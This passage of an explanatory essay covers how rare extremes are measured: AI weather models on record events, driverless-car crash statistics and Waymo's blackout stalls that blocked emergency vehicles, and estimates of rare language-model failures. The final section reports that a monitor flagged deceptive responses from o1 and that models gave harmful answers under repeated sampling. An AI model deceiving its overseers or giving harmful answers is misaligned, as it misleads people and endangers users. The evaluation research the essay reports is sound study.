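Because the researchers chose what to remove and had a control, the experiment supports the claim that the missing storms caused the poor forecasts. But the 5,100 forecasts cover only 20 storms, one kind of extreme and one model, and newer models already existed. "Category 5" also refers to a storm's strength in ERA5, which tends to make cyclones too weak. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because those models learn in a similar way, but they acknowledge that this is a prediction and that models may be able to learn some other extremes from milder examples.

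### The test on real records

Another approach is to leave the training data unchanged and test the models on later weather that breaks the records in it. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 that broke records in the 1979–2017 training data. They defined records separately for each place on a global grid and each calendar month. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

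One study compared five AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, versions of both adapted for daily operational use, and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. HRES calculates the weather from physical equations. Across all weather over land in 2020, most of the AI models beat HRES on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. But HRES was better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, the time between making a forecast and the moment it describes. The pattern was the same in 2018.

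The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the ones they missed. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if their forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. The storms forecast in Sun and colleagues' experiments stopped strengthening in a similar way. HRES's errors grew much less with the margin, and for cold records they hardly changed.

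The AI models also tended to make errors on the same events, and Zhang and colleagues think shared training data may be the reason. Using three of these models would therefore protect a weather service less than using three models whose errors were independent.

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell can be unfair, because a model that forecast records every day would score very well. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on the cases where the forecast itself exceeded the old record, which penalizes false alarms, and HRES still performed better. The count of 162,751 heat records can overstate the strength of the evidence, because a single heat wave can break records in thousands of neighboring grid cells, and the records therefore represent far fewer separate events.

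### Why an average hides extremes

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison treats two kinds of forecast as the same. A point forecast gives a single value, such as 37°C. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values and how likely each is. It is usually an ensemble, a set of forecasts each showing a different way the weather could develop.

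The AI models in the earlier study give point forecasts, and Wessel and colleagues trace the trouble to how developers train such models. Training minimizes the squared error. If $Y$ is the uncertain temperature and $f$ the forecast, the expected squared error is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{d}{df}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f)^2\big] = 2\big(f-\mathbb{E}[Y]\big) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

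The best forecast by this measure is therefore the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 20 percent chance of 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. The average is 37.2°C. A model that forecasts this average does what its developers asked of it, but people reading the forecast would not know there is a 20 percent chance of a record. In a good ensemble of 50 members, about ten would be above 40°C. Google's *Benefits and limitations*, a guide to the company's weather models, describes the same effect, with point forecasts from such models becoming smoother at longer lead times.

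HRES also gives a single value, but it comes from one physical simulation rather than an average, so it can be as extreme as real weather. A simplified example shows how much difference this can make. Temperatures are expressed as departures from normal, in standard deviations. Suppose a physics-based run $H$ varies as much as the real weather, has a correlation of 0.9 with it, and both follow Gaussian distributions. The forecast derived from $H$ with the lowest squared error is then $0.9H$, which is $H$ pulled slightly toward normal.

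| | Physics-based run, $H$ | Averaged forecast, $0.9H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error, all days | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Average forecast when the true value is 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| Typical (root-mean-square) error when the true value is 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

The averaged forecast is slightly better overall but clearly worse on the extreme days, although it contains the same information, since dividing it by 0.9 recovers $H$. Both forecasts also fall short by more on more extreme days, on average by 19% of the true value for the averaged forecast and 10% for $H$. Averaging would therefore produce errors that grow with the margin of a record, even in a model with no trouble extrapolating. This weakens one of Zhang and colleagues' main reasons for diagnosing an extrapolation problem.

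Averaging may not explain all of the findings, though. The outcome is less uncertain at short lead times, so averaging should mute extremes less there. If the correlation in the example were 0.99, the shortfalls on a day with a true value of 3 would be only 0.03 and 0.06. But Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap between HRES and the AI models at short lead times. This casts doubt on the averaging explanation but doesn't refute it, because AI models generally do relatively better at longer lead times, which could hide the effect of averaging there.

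### How often ensembles missed a heat record

In their own test, Wessel and colleagues compared two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherGen (the operational version of GenCast) and WeatherNext 2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. They also tested the physics-based ensemble after a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely publish raw model output. They defined a heat record as any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and time of day.

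| Ensemble | Members | Heat records above every member | Records observed per record forecast | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 50 | 39–45% | 1.48 | baseline |
| Physics-based, corrected | 51 | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 56 | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 64 | 9–17% | about 0.97 | 24% |

The third column covers lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the last two cover forecasts three days ahead. The Brier score is the average of $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave to a record and $o$ is 1 if the record happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30 percent scores 0.49 if the record happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

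The share of records above every member is easy to misread, because even an excellent ensemble will miss some records completely. If it correctly gives a record a 1 percent chance, all 64 members will fall short about half the time. An ensemble can also reduce its misses by spreading its members too widely. The corrected physics-based ensemble missed about as few records as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast many more records than happened. The AI systems kept a clear lead on the Brier score, which penalizes such overforecasting.

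The misses behind the 39–45 percent probably came from an ensemble that was too narrow and too cool near the ground, since a simple correction removed most of them. The correction adjusts the average and spread of the forecasts at each location, using the physics-based model's errors in 2018 and 2019. The misses are therefore poor evidence that physical equations can't produce record heat.

Even the list of records depends on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting conditions of the HRES forecasts, which contained 795,818 record cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 cases appeared in both. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble gave better probabilities than both AI systems for records three days ahead. When scored against 5,778 weather stations, the AI systems again did better, though their advantage on misses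 was smaller. There, 50–52 percent of records exceeded the forecasts of every AI ensemble member, compared with 62–63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. All the ensembles missed more records at stations because a thermometer at one spot can reach greater extremes than the average over a grid cell about 25 kilometers wide.

### Whether the records were new to the models

An event tests extrapolation only if it lies outside the model's training data. Wessel and colleagues' records exceed everything from 1979 to 2017, but the training data for both AI systems extended past 2017. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), which describes the model behind WeatherNext 2, reports that the WeatherGen forecasts for each year came from a version trained on data up to the start of that year. The 2022 version had therefore learned from the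 weather of 2018 to 2021. A July afternoon in 2022 could be hotter than every July afternoon from 1979 to 2017 at some location and still be cooler than one in 2019 that was in the training set.

It is less clear whether WeatherNext 2 was tested on weather it had never seen. Alet and colleagues used 2022 data to check the model during development, then trained the final version on data through the end of 2022 and tested it on 2023. Google's archive of WeatherNext 2 forecasts begins in January 2022, but neither the archive's catalog entry nor Google's model specification gives a training cutoff for the version that produced them. If the final version produced the 2022 forecasts, it had already trained on the weather in the test. If an earlier version did, its developers had still used that year to choose the design. The WeatherNext 2 results are therefore weaker evidence about unseen events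 than the WeatherGen results.

The cleanest evidence in Wessel and colleagues' paper comes from a side comparison for 2020, which used a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the released ERA5 version was trained on data from 1979 to 2018. If Wessel and colleagues' forecasts came from the same version, only one year separates their record baseline from the end of the training data. This model clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on records when scored against ERA5, but it did worst of all when scored against the HRES starting conditions. Wessel and colleagues warn that scoring against ERA5 favors models trained on it.

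A further difficulty, which also affects Zhang and colleagues' records, is that records are local. The 2022 heat wave broke records in London, but the training data included many hotter afternoons from other parts of the world. If AI models can apply what they learn in one place to another, as FourCastNet partly did between oceans, then a local record may not be out of distribution at all. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example, the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024, which GraphCast forecast well, perhaps because similar storms had struck elsewhere. Success on local records is therefore like success in the experiment where strong storms were missing from one ocean, and it doesn't show how a model would perform on an event unlike any in its training set.

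Wessel and colleagues removed nothing from the training data, and they say their results don't rule out problems with extrapolation. They recommend complementing their work with experiments that do remove data. Such an experiment would take a lot of computation with a current model. Alet and colleagues' system combines four networks that each took about 490 chip-days to train, so retraining the whole system once would take nearly 2,000 chip-days.

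A forecaster choosing a system during a heat wave mainly needs to know which one gives better probabilities, whatever it was trained on. The ensemble results are good evidence that AI models can compete with physics-based models on this, at least for temperature in one year. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts of heat far beyond anything on record.

### Better tracks and weak winds

Chalumeau and colleagues similarly compared AI ensembles with the European Centre's on 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least Category 1, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. To score a forecast of a storm's position, they turned the ensemble members' predicted positions into a smooth probability map and checked how much probability fell on the storm's actual position. Unlike an average position, this works when an ensemble splits into groups. If half the members predict that a typhoon will go north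 and half predict that it will go west, the average position is somewhere in between, where no member predicted it would go.

The model behind WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of the 41 storms compared from 2025. The operational version of GenCast did better than the ensemble for 78 percent. The comparison left out the year's other 12 storms because too few ensemble members produced a recognizable storm, so the 90 percent describes accuracy only once a model has formed the storm. Every test case was a storm that occurred, so the comparison couldn't count false alarms.

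Both AI systems, however, underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within about 10 percent of the reference on average. Using ensembles instead of point forecasts had not removed this weakness. Chalumeau and colleagues calculated the maximum wind in each ensemble member before averaging, so the bias doesn't come simply from averaging over storms in different places.

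The results of Chalumeau and colleagues suggest another possible source of the bias. ERA5, which supplied most of the training data, itself makes cyclone winds too weak. Google later adjusted both systems with data containing stronger winds, but the strength of their storms stayed closer to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues note that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the bias. If it did, the training data included strong cyclones, but with weakened winds. A training set can thus contain a rare event and still misrepresent it, and adding more storms from the same source would repeat the error.

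The models did roughly reproduce the tendency of real cyclones to have stronger winds when their pressure is lower. The rank correlation between pressure and wind, which compares only their ordering, was −0.83 and −0.84 in the AI forecasts and −0.88 in the reference data. A model can put storms in the right order of strength without getting the forces inside each one to balance, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the broken gradient-wind balance in FourCastNet.

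These results are consistent with the removal experiment, because Chalumeau and colleagues left the strong storms in the training data. Even FourCastNet models that had never seen a strong cyclone forecast cyclone paths well, so good tracks don't show whether a model can extrapolate. Testing whether probabilistic models share FourCastNet's problem would require training one without strong cyclones and checking its intensity forecasts. It might give unseen storms a small but useful probability, or every forecast in its ensemble might stay below the strongest intensity in its training data.

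### Generating the missing storms

If models can't learn to predict strong storms from weak ones, developers could try adding strong storms to the training set. Since real examples are missing, they would have to generate them, and the result depends on the method they use.

Generative AI models, the kind that produce images, are one candidate, but Sun and colleagues point out that nobody has shown them producing physically realistic weather more extreme than their training data. Training a generative model repeatedly on its own output can also make it worse, a failure called model collapse. The first problem also affects a popular plan to simulate thousands of years of climate with fast AI models and count the extremes. If the model learned from 40 years of data and can't go beyond them, a 10,000-year simulation will contain many storms but little new information about the strongest ones.

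Physics-based models are a better source because their equations still apply to storms that nobody has recorded. But a strong storm may turn up only once in hundreds of simulated years, and these models are slow. Rare-event sampling reduces the cost by concentrating on simulations that seem to be heading for an extreme. Suppose that a 1-in-1,000 summer develops in three stages and that a simulation has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each stage:

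$$\Pr(\text{extreme summer}) = \frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Researchers start 100 simulations. After the first stage, they keep the 10 or so that look most likely to produce an extreme summer, make ten copies of each with tiny differences, and continue. They do the same after the second stage. At the end, about 10 of the 100 simulations contain an extreme summer. Ordinary simulation would need about 10,000 summers to produce as many. Multiplying the fractions that survived each stage also gives an estimate of the true probability of such a summer.

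AI can speed this up by quickly forecasting which simulations are worth copying. This is a fairly safe use of a model that might be wrong about extremes, because the physics-based model still produces the weather and the calculation still corrects for the copying. Poor forecasts would waste computing time and make the estimate noisier. Sun and colleagues consider this approach promising and suggest adding the resulting storms to the AI model's training set.

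The sampling has limits. Copies of the same simulation share a history, so ten extreme summers may be variations on one or two. The estimated probability comes from the physics-based model, so it will be wrong if that model makes such summers too rare or too common. Researchers must also choose a target, such as the average temperature of a summer or the pressure at the center of a cyclone, and the sampling will produce extremes only of that target.

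Hakim and Agrawal's *Gray Swan Factory* search, which produced the Sandy-like version of Hurricane Fiona, finds striking storms more directly. The search doesn't by itself show how likely those storms are, because it looks for the changes with the largest effect rather than typical ones. It can also find storms that result from faults in the model. In the removal experiment, a few forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but Sun and colleagues found that those forecasts had become numerically unstable and were about to break down. An automatic search for the lowest pressure would have picked out those runs. Someone therefore has to check that a generated storm obeys the laws of physics before using it to train a model.

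Even a realistic artificial storm is hard to add to the training data. FourCastNet learns from snapshots of the whole globe, so developers have to fit the storm into the surrounding atmosphere without creating winds and pressures that couldn't exist together. Sun and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Developers could test any solution by adding artificial Category 5 storms to their training set that lacks strong cyclones, retraining the model, and checking whether its forecasts of the 20 real storms improve.

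## What driverless cars show about measuring rare accidents

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the amount of exposure, and for most AI systems nobody publishes both. Driverless cars are an exception. US regulators require companies to report crashes, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the miles its cars drive with no human at the wheel. Driverless cars are therefore a good test of how well counting accidents can measure the rate of rare ones.

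### Why the miles matter

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an analyst could learn about driverless cars from news reports alone. It compared 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media coverage, with the collisions that companies testing in California must report to the state. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

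They also used each source to sort every month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed in 15.3 percent of months, while chance alone would have produced agreement in 9.7 percent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153-0.097}{1-0.097} \approx 0.06$$

The sources disagree partly because the news reports also included crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. But media coverage was still clearly a poor substitute for the mandatory reports.

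Mileage data made it possible to track the rate of incidents, which neither count could show alone. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the news stayed about the same each month while companies drove more miles, so incidents per million miles fell. This fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can partly make up for missing data. Using only the incident reports, they identified when Waymo and its rival Cruise began having incidents in California and when Cruise stopped. This is a weak test because people who work on AI incidents probably already knew that history.

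### The curse of rarity

Most of the miles a driverless car records contain little information about danger. When the events that matter are extremely rare, learning about them takes an enormous amount of data. Liu and Feng call this problem the "curse of rarity", and the noisy training steps they describe are one part of it.

Liu and Feng cite a rate of about one disengagement (a switch from automated to human control) per 50,000 miles of testing in California in 2021. Human driving in the United States results in about one death per 92 million miles. At those rates, a company would record about 1,800 disengagements for every death, and most of the disengagements would involve little danger.

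Rarity also makes dangers hard to recognize. If a hazard appears in one scene in a million, and a camera system raises a false alarm in one harmless scene in a thousand, the system will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real hazard. A car that brakes at each alarm would be almost unusable, but making the system less sensitive could cause it to miss the hazard.

The number of possible driving situations makes this worse. If a situation has ten features, such as the weather, the road layout and the behavior of the nearest cyclist, and each has ten possible values, there are 10 billion combinations. A fleet that encountered a new combination every mile would have covered less than 3 percent of them after 271 million miles. Real traffic has far more than ten features, and they change from second to second.

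Developers don't need to collect every combination, because most are harmless and a model can apply what it learned in one situation to another. But the weather experiments suggest that this transfer works best between events with similar causes and strength. Developers can't easily tell which of the missing combinations are both dangerous and unlike anything in the training set.

### How many miles would be enough

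Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. The formula behind the rule of three, solved for the number of miles $n$ without a death that would give 95 percent confidence, becomes

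$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-1.09\times10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million}$$

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the distance.

Even a safe fleet could easily fail this test, because a single death ends it. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers has a 5 percent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22 percent for a fleet with half the human death rate and 74 percent for one with a tenth of the human rate. A death during the test therefore doesn't show that the cars are worse than human drivers.

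A more realistic test allows for deaths and compares their number with the number human drivers would have caused over the same distance. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement at 95 percent confidence. The figure is 161 million miles for reported injuries, which are about 70 times as common as deaths.

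*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes such models for relying on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The 275 million figure is unaffected because it comes from an exact formula, and the 11 billion figure is hardly affected because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance. But the inaccuracy matters for much safer cars. For a fleet with 80 percent fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a perfect record requires 275 million. The Poisson distribution, which suits small counts, gives about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths. Demonstrating a large improvement therefore takes far fewer miles than demonstrating a small one, but it still takes hundreds of millions.

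### What 271 million miles can settle

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers on similar roads in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
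| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Death alone | not reported separately | not reported separately | unknown |

For injuries and airbag deployments, the differences are too large to be due to chance. The serious-injury result is also statistically significant, but judging from the percentages, Waymo had only about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. A few more crashes would noticeably change that estimate. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category if it can't obtain the police report, so the true number may be higher.

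These are a company's figures about its own product, but independent research also found fewer crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Driverless-car companies had to report even tiny scrapes, while human drivers often report nothing. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read descriptions of the incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test for driverless Waymo cars, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent.

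The judgments were subjective, but the researchers included crashes they marked as "maybe", which works against Waymo. The injury figures have a separate problem, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. The airbag figures avoid this problem, since airbags can deploy in an empty car.

The smaller sample contained only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether the rate was higher or lower than for human drivers. The estimated rate was 1.19 times the human rate, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set has 9 cyclist crashes with injuries, compared with 65 expected from human drivers. The two data sets use different definitions, but more miles can settle this kind of question. Even the larger set is too small for some types of crash. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared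 with about 13 expected from human drivers, and that difference could be due to chance.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about 1.1 vehicles would be expected to be involved in fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a 33 percent chance of none. The human rate counts vehicles rather than deaths and excludes freeways, so it isn't directly comparable with RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

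Over 271 million miles, the same rate would produce about six. If all of Waymo's three or so crashes in the "serious injury or death" category were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of having so few. If none were fatal, the chance would be well below 1 percent. This calculation is rough because it applies an older rate to newer miles and to Atlanta, which was not in the study. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

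More miles will help only if they remain relevant to the cars being assessed. Waymo combines data from many versions of its software because separating the data by version would leave too few miles for each. The current version could therefore have a new flaw that barely affects the combined results. We also can't infer from the results how safe other companies' cars are. Waymo was the only company that published enough mileage data for Teoh and colleagues to calculate a rate.

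Engineers can judge a car's safety on more than its mileage, though. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the useful question is how much driving adds to the evidence engineers had before the car went on the road. That earlier evidence, much of it from simulation, serves as the prior.

### Concentrating on dangerous situations

An ordinary simulation of traffic has the same problem as real driving, because almost nothing dangerous happens. Importance sampling reduces the problem by simulating dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then giving each one less weight in the result. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, give the standard formula:

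$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here $x_i$ is a simulated situation and $I(x_i)$ is 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The situation has probability $p(x_i)$ in real traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the simulation, and its weight is $p(x_i)/q(x_i)$.

As an invented example, another driver cuts in dangerously close in 1 of every 10,000 encounters, and the driverless car crashes in 1 percent of those cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is one in a million encounters, so a million ordinary simulations would produce about one crash. An engineer instead makes half of the simulated encounters close cut-ins. Each one then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Out of 10,000 simulations, about 5,000 are close cut-ins and 50 end in a crash, which gives

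$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

With 50 crashes, the typical error is about 14 percent. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million encounters to do as well.

Sarkar and Czarnecki applied this idea to cut-ins. They modeled other drivers as people who value progress and safety to different degrees and don't always choose the best action, then searched for the kinds of driver most likely to cause a dangerous encounter. Their method was about 10,000 times as fast as ordinary random simulation. But they described each situation with only two variables, the other car's speed and the gap between the cars, and used a simple formula to control the car under test.

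Importance sampling becomes much harder with more variables. The weight of a whole situation is the product of the weights for its parts, so small variations multiply. If the average squared weight for each independent variable is 1.5, it is 2.25 for two variables and about 640 million for fifty. A few simulations with huge weights then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng, this is why most such methods handle only short scenes with a few other vehicles. One way to limit the growth is to alter only the moments that can lead to a crash, but someone has to identify those moments correctly.

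As with the simulated extreme summers, the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator's probabilities. If close cut-ins really happen in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, the estimate in the example would be five times too low, and its error margin would look just as small. More simulations would reduce only the random error.

A worse problem arises when the simulator leaves out a dangerous situation entirely. The formula gives an unbiased estimate only if $q$ is above zero for every real situation that can end in a crash. A situation that the simulator can't generate has a $q$ of zero and adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. Engineers can increase the frequency of any situation they have modeled, but they can't use the method to find the ones they forgot. Events involving many cars at once are an obvious candidate for omission, since simulations often test one car at a time.

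### When a whole fleet has the same problem

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of intersections where the traffic lights had gone out, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

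Waymo cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that its choice is safe. Waymo cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to a company statement quoted in an analysis by Stanford CIS, a law and technology center. But many cars requested confirmation at around the same time, which created a backlog and left cars waiting in the road for answers.

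City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company. San Francisco's mayor said that Waymo cars had blocked some emergency vehicles and that he had asked the company's chief executive to take the cars off the road (Axios, 2025, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*).

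The extent of the harm is uncertain. A Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFMTA, the city's transportation agency, cited three events in a filing in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response, but said that city records can't give a complete picture. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the outage and the number of dark signals. Human drivers would have faced jams without robotaxis, so the 1,600 stops don't measure how much congestion Waymo added.

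The blackout shows how a problem that is minor for one car can become serious for a fleet, though it was far from a catastrophe. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the backlog can grow so quickly. A fleet has 1,000 cars, and each normally asks for help once per hour of driving. Answering takes 30 seconds, so 12 remote workers can handle 1,440 requests an hour. On a normal day they have time to spare, and about 8 cars are waiting at any moment.

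During a blackout, each car needs help after every six minutes of driving. The workers still answer 1,440 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about once every 42 minutes. It drives for six of those minutes and waits for the other 36, so about 860 cars are stopped at any moment. Requests per hour of driving rose tenfold, but the number of stopped cars rose about a hundredfold. Testing one car at one dark signal would not reveal this, because no other cars would be waiting for help.

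Accidents per mile can't capture this kind of failure, because an average doesn't show whether events happen together. Take two fleets of 1,000 cars. In one, each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stalling on any day, independently of the others. In the other, all the cars work perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when they all stall. Both fleets average one stall a day, and if they drive the same distance they have the same number of stalls per mile. But the first fleet will almost never have even ten stalls in a day, while the second will block streets across the city about once every three years. The variance in the number of daily stalls shows the difference:

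$$\text{Var} = Np(1-p)\,\big[1+(N-1)\rho\big]$$

$N$ is the number of cars, $p$ the chance that each one stalls and $\rho$ the correlation between any two cars. The variance is about 1 for the independent fleet, where $\rho = 0$, and 999 for the fleet that stalls together, where $\rho = 1$. A correlation of just 0.01 would make the variance 11 times as large as in the independent fleet. The harm can also grow faster than the number of stalled cars, because traffic can usually get around one stalled car but may have no way around a hundred.

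Shared failures also change what counts as exposure. Each mile is roughly a separate trial for a crash that depends on one car and its immediate surroundings, but for a failure caused by a citywide blackout, each blackout is a trial. If a fleet had come through three blackouts without trouble, the chance of trouble in the next one could still be as high as 63 percent under the exact version of the rule of three, whether the cars had driven a million miles or a billion.

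Crash statistics may also miss harm caused by stopped cars. Waymo's data include collisions in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car. But if a stopped car delays a fire engine without being hit, there is no crash to count, even if someone dies in the fire. A better record of shared failures would include the largest number of cars stopped at once and the longest delay to an emergency vehicle. Companies could also overload their remote-assistance systems in tests, before a real emergency overloads them.

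Three days after the outage, Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power failures. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that the update would go to the whole fleet. No city could retrain all its human drivers that quickly, but a fleet-wide update could also spread a new flaw to every car.

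## Estimating rare language-model failures from tests

The developer of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can collect evidence much faster than a driverless-car company, which has to drive its cars to get it. The developer can ask the model the same question 10,000 times, calculate the exact probability of a given answer, or alter the model so that failures become common. Researchers use these techniques to estimate the rates of failures that an ordinary test would probably miss.

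### The gap between testing and use

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in public use process billions a day. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives two examples of what testers report. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 0.17 percent of the o1 model's responses to 100,000 artificial prompts, or about 170 responses, which is enough to estimate a rate. A study of another OpenAI model recorded no failures of one kind in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 930, or about 1,100 failures a day in a model used a million times a day.

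Many tests also look at only one answer per query. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with words chosen at random from its output distribution, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

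Some of that rise could come from grading mistakes, because another language model judged the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, a request with 10,000 harmless answers would have a 63 percent chance of at least one flag. Errors can't have been that frequent on every request, since Olmo-3-7B had no flags on 82 percent of them, but they could have inflated the figures for other models.

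### Forecasting the worst query

Two queries can both pass a test even though one came much closer to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to forecast failures that the test didn't contain. They first measure each query's elicitation probability $p$, the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. They then convert $p$ to a score:

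$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

The score rises with $p$. Next, they take the ten highest scores among the $m$ test queries. If a score ranks $i$-th, they estimate that a fraction $i/(m+1)$ of all queries would score at least as high. Writing $S(\psi)$ for that fraction, they fit a straight line to its logarithm:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Finally, they extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ would exceed, and convert it back to a probability:

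$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

This $p_n$ is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries in use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that chance falls in a straight line. The theory doesn't guarantee that language models follow this pattern. Jones and colleagues expect it by analogy with training, where a model's loss tends to fall as a power of the computation used. Searching more queries for the worst one is a little like optimizing for longer.

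The following example uses invented numbers. A developer tests about 1,000 queries and, to keep the arithmetic simple, fits the line to two points instead of ten.

| How rare the query is | Elicitation probability | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | forecast |

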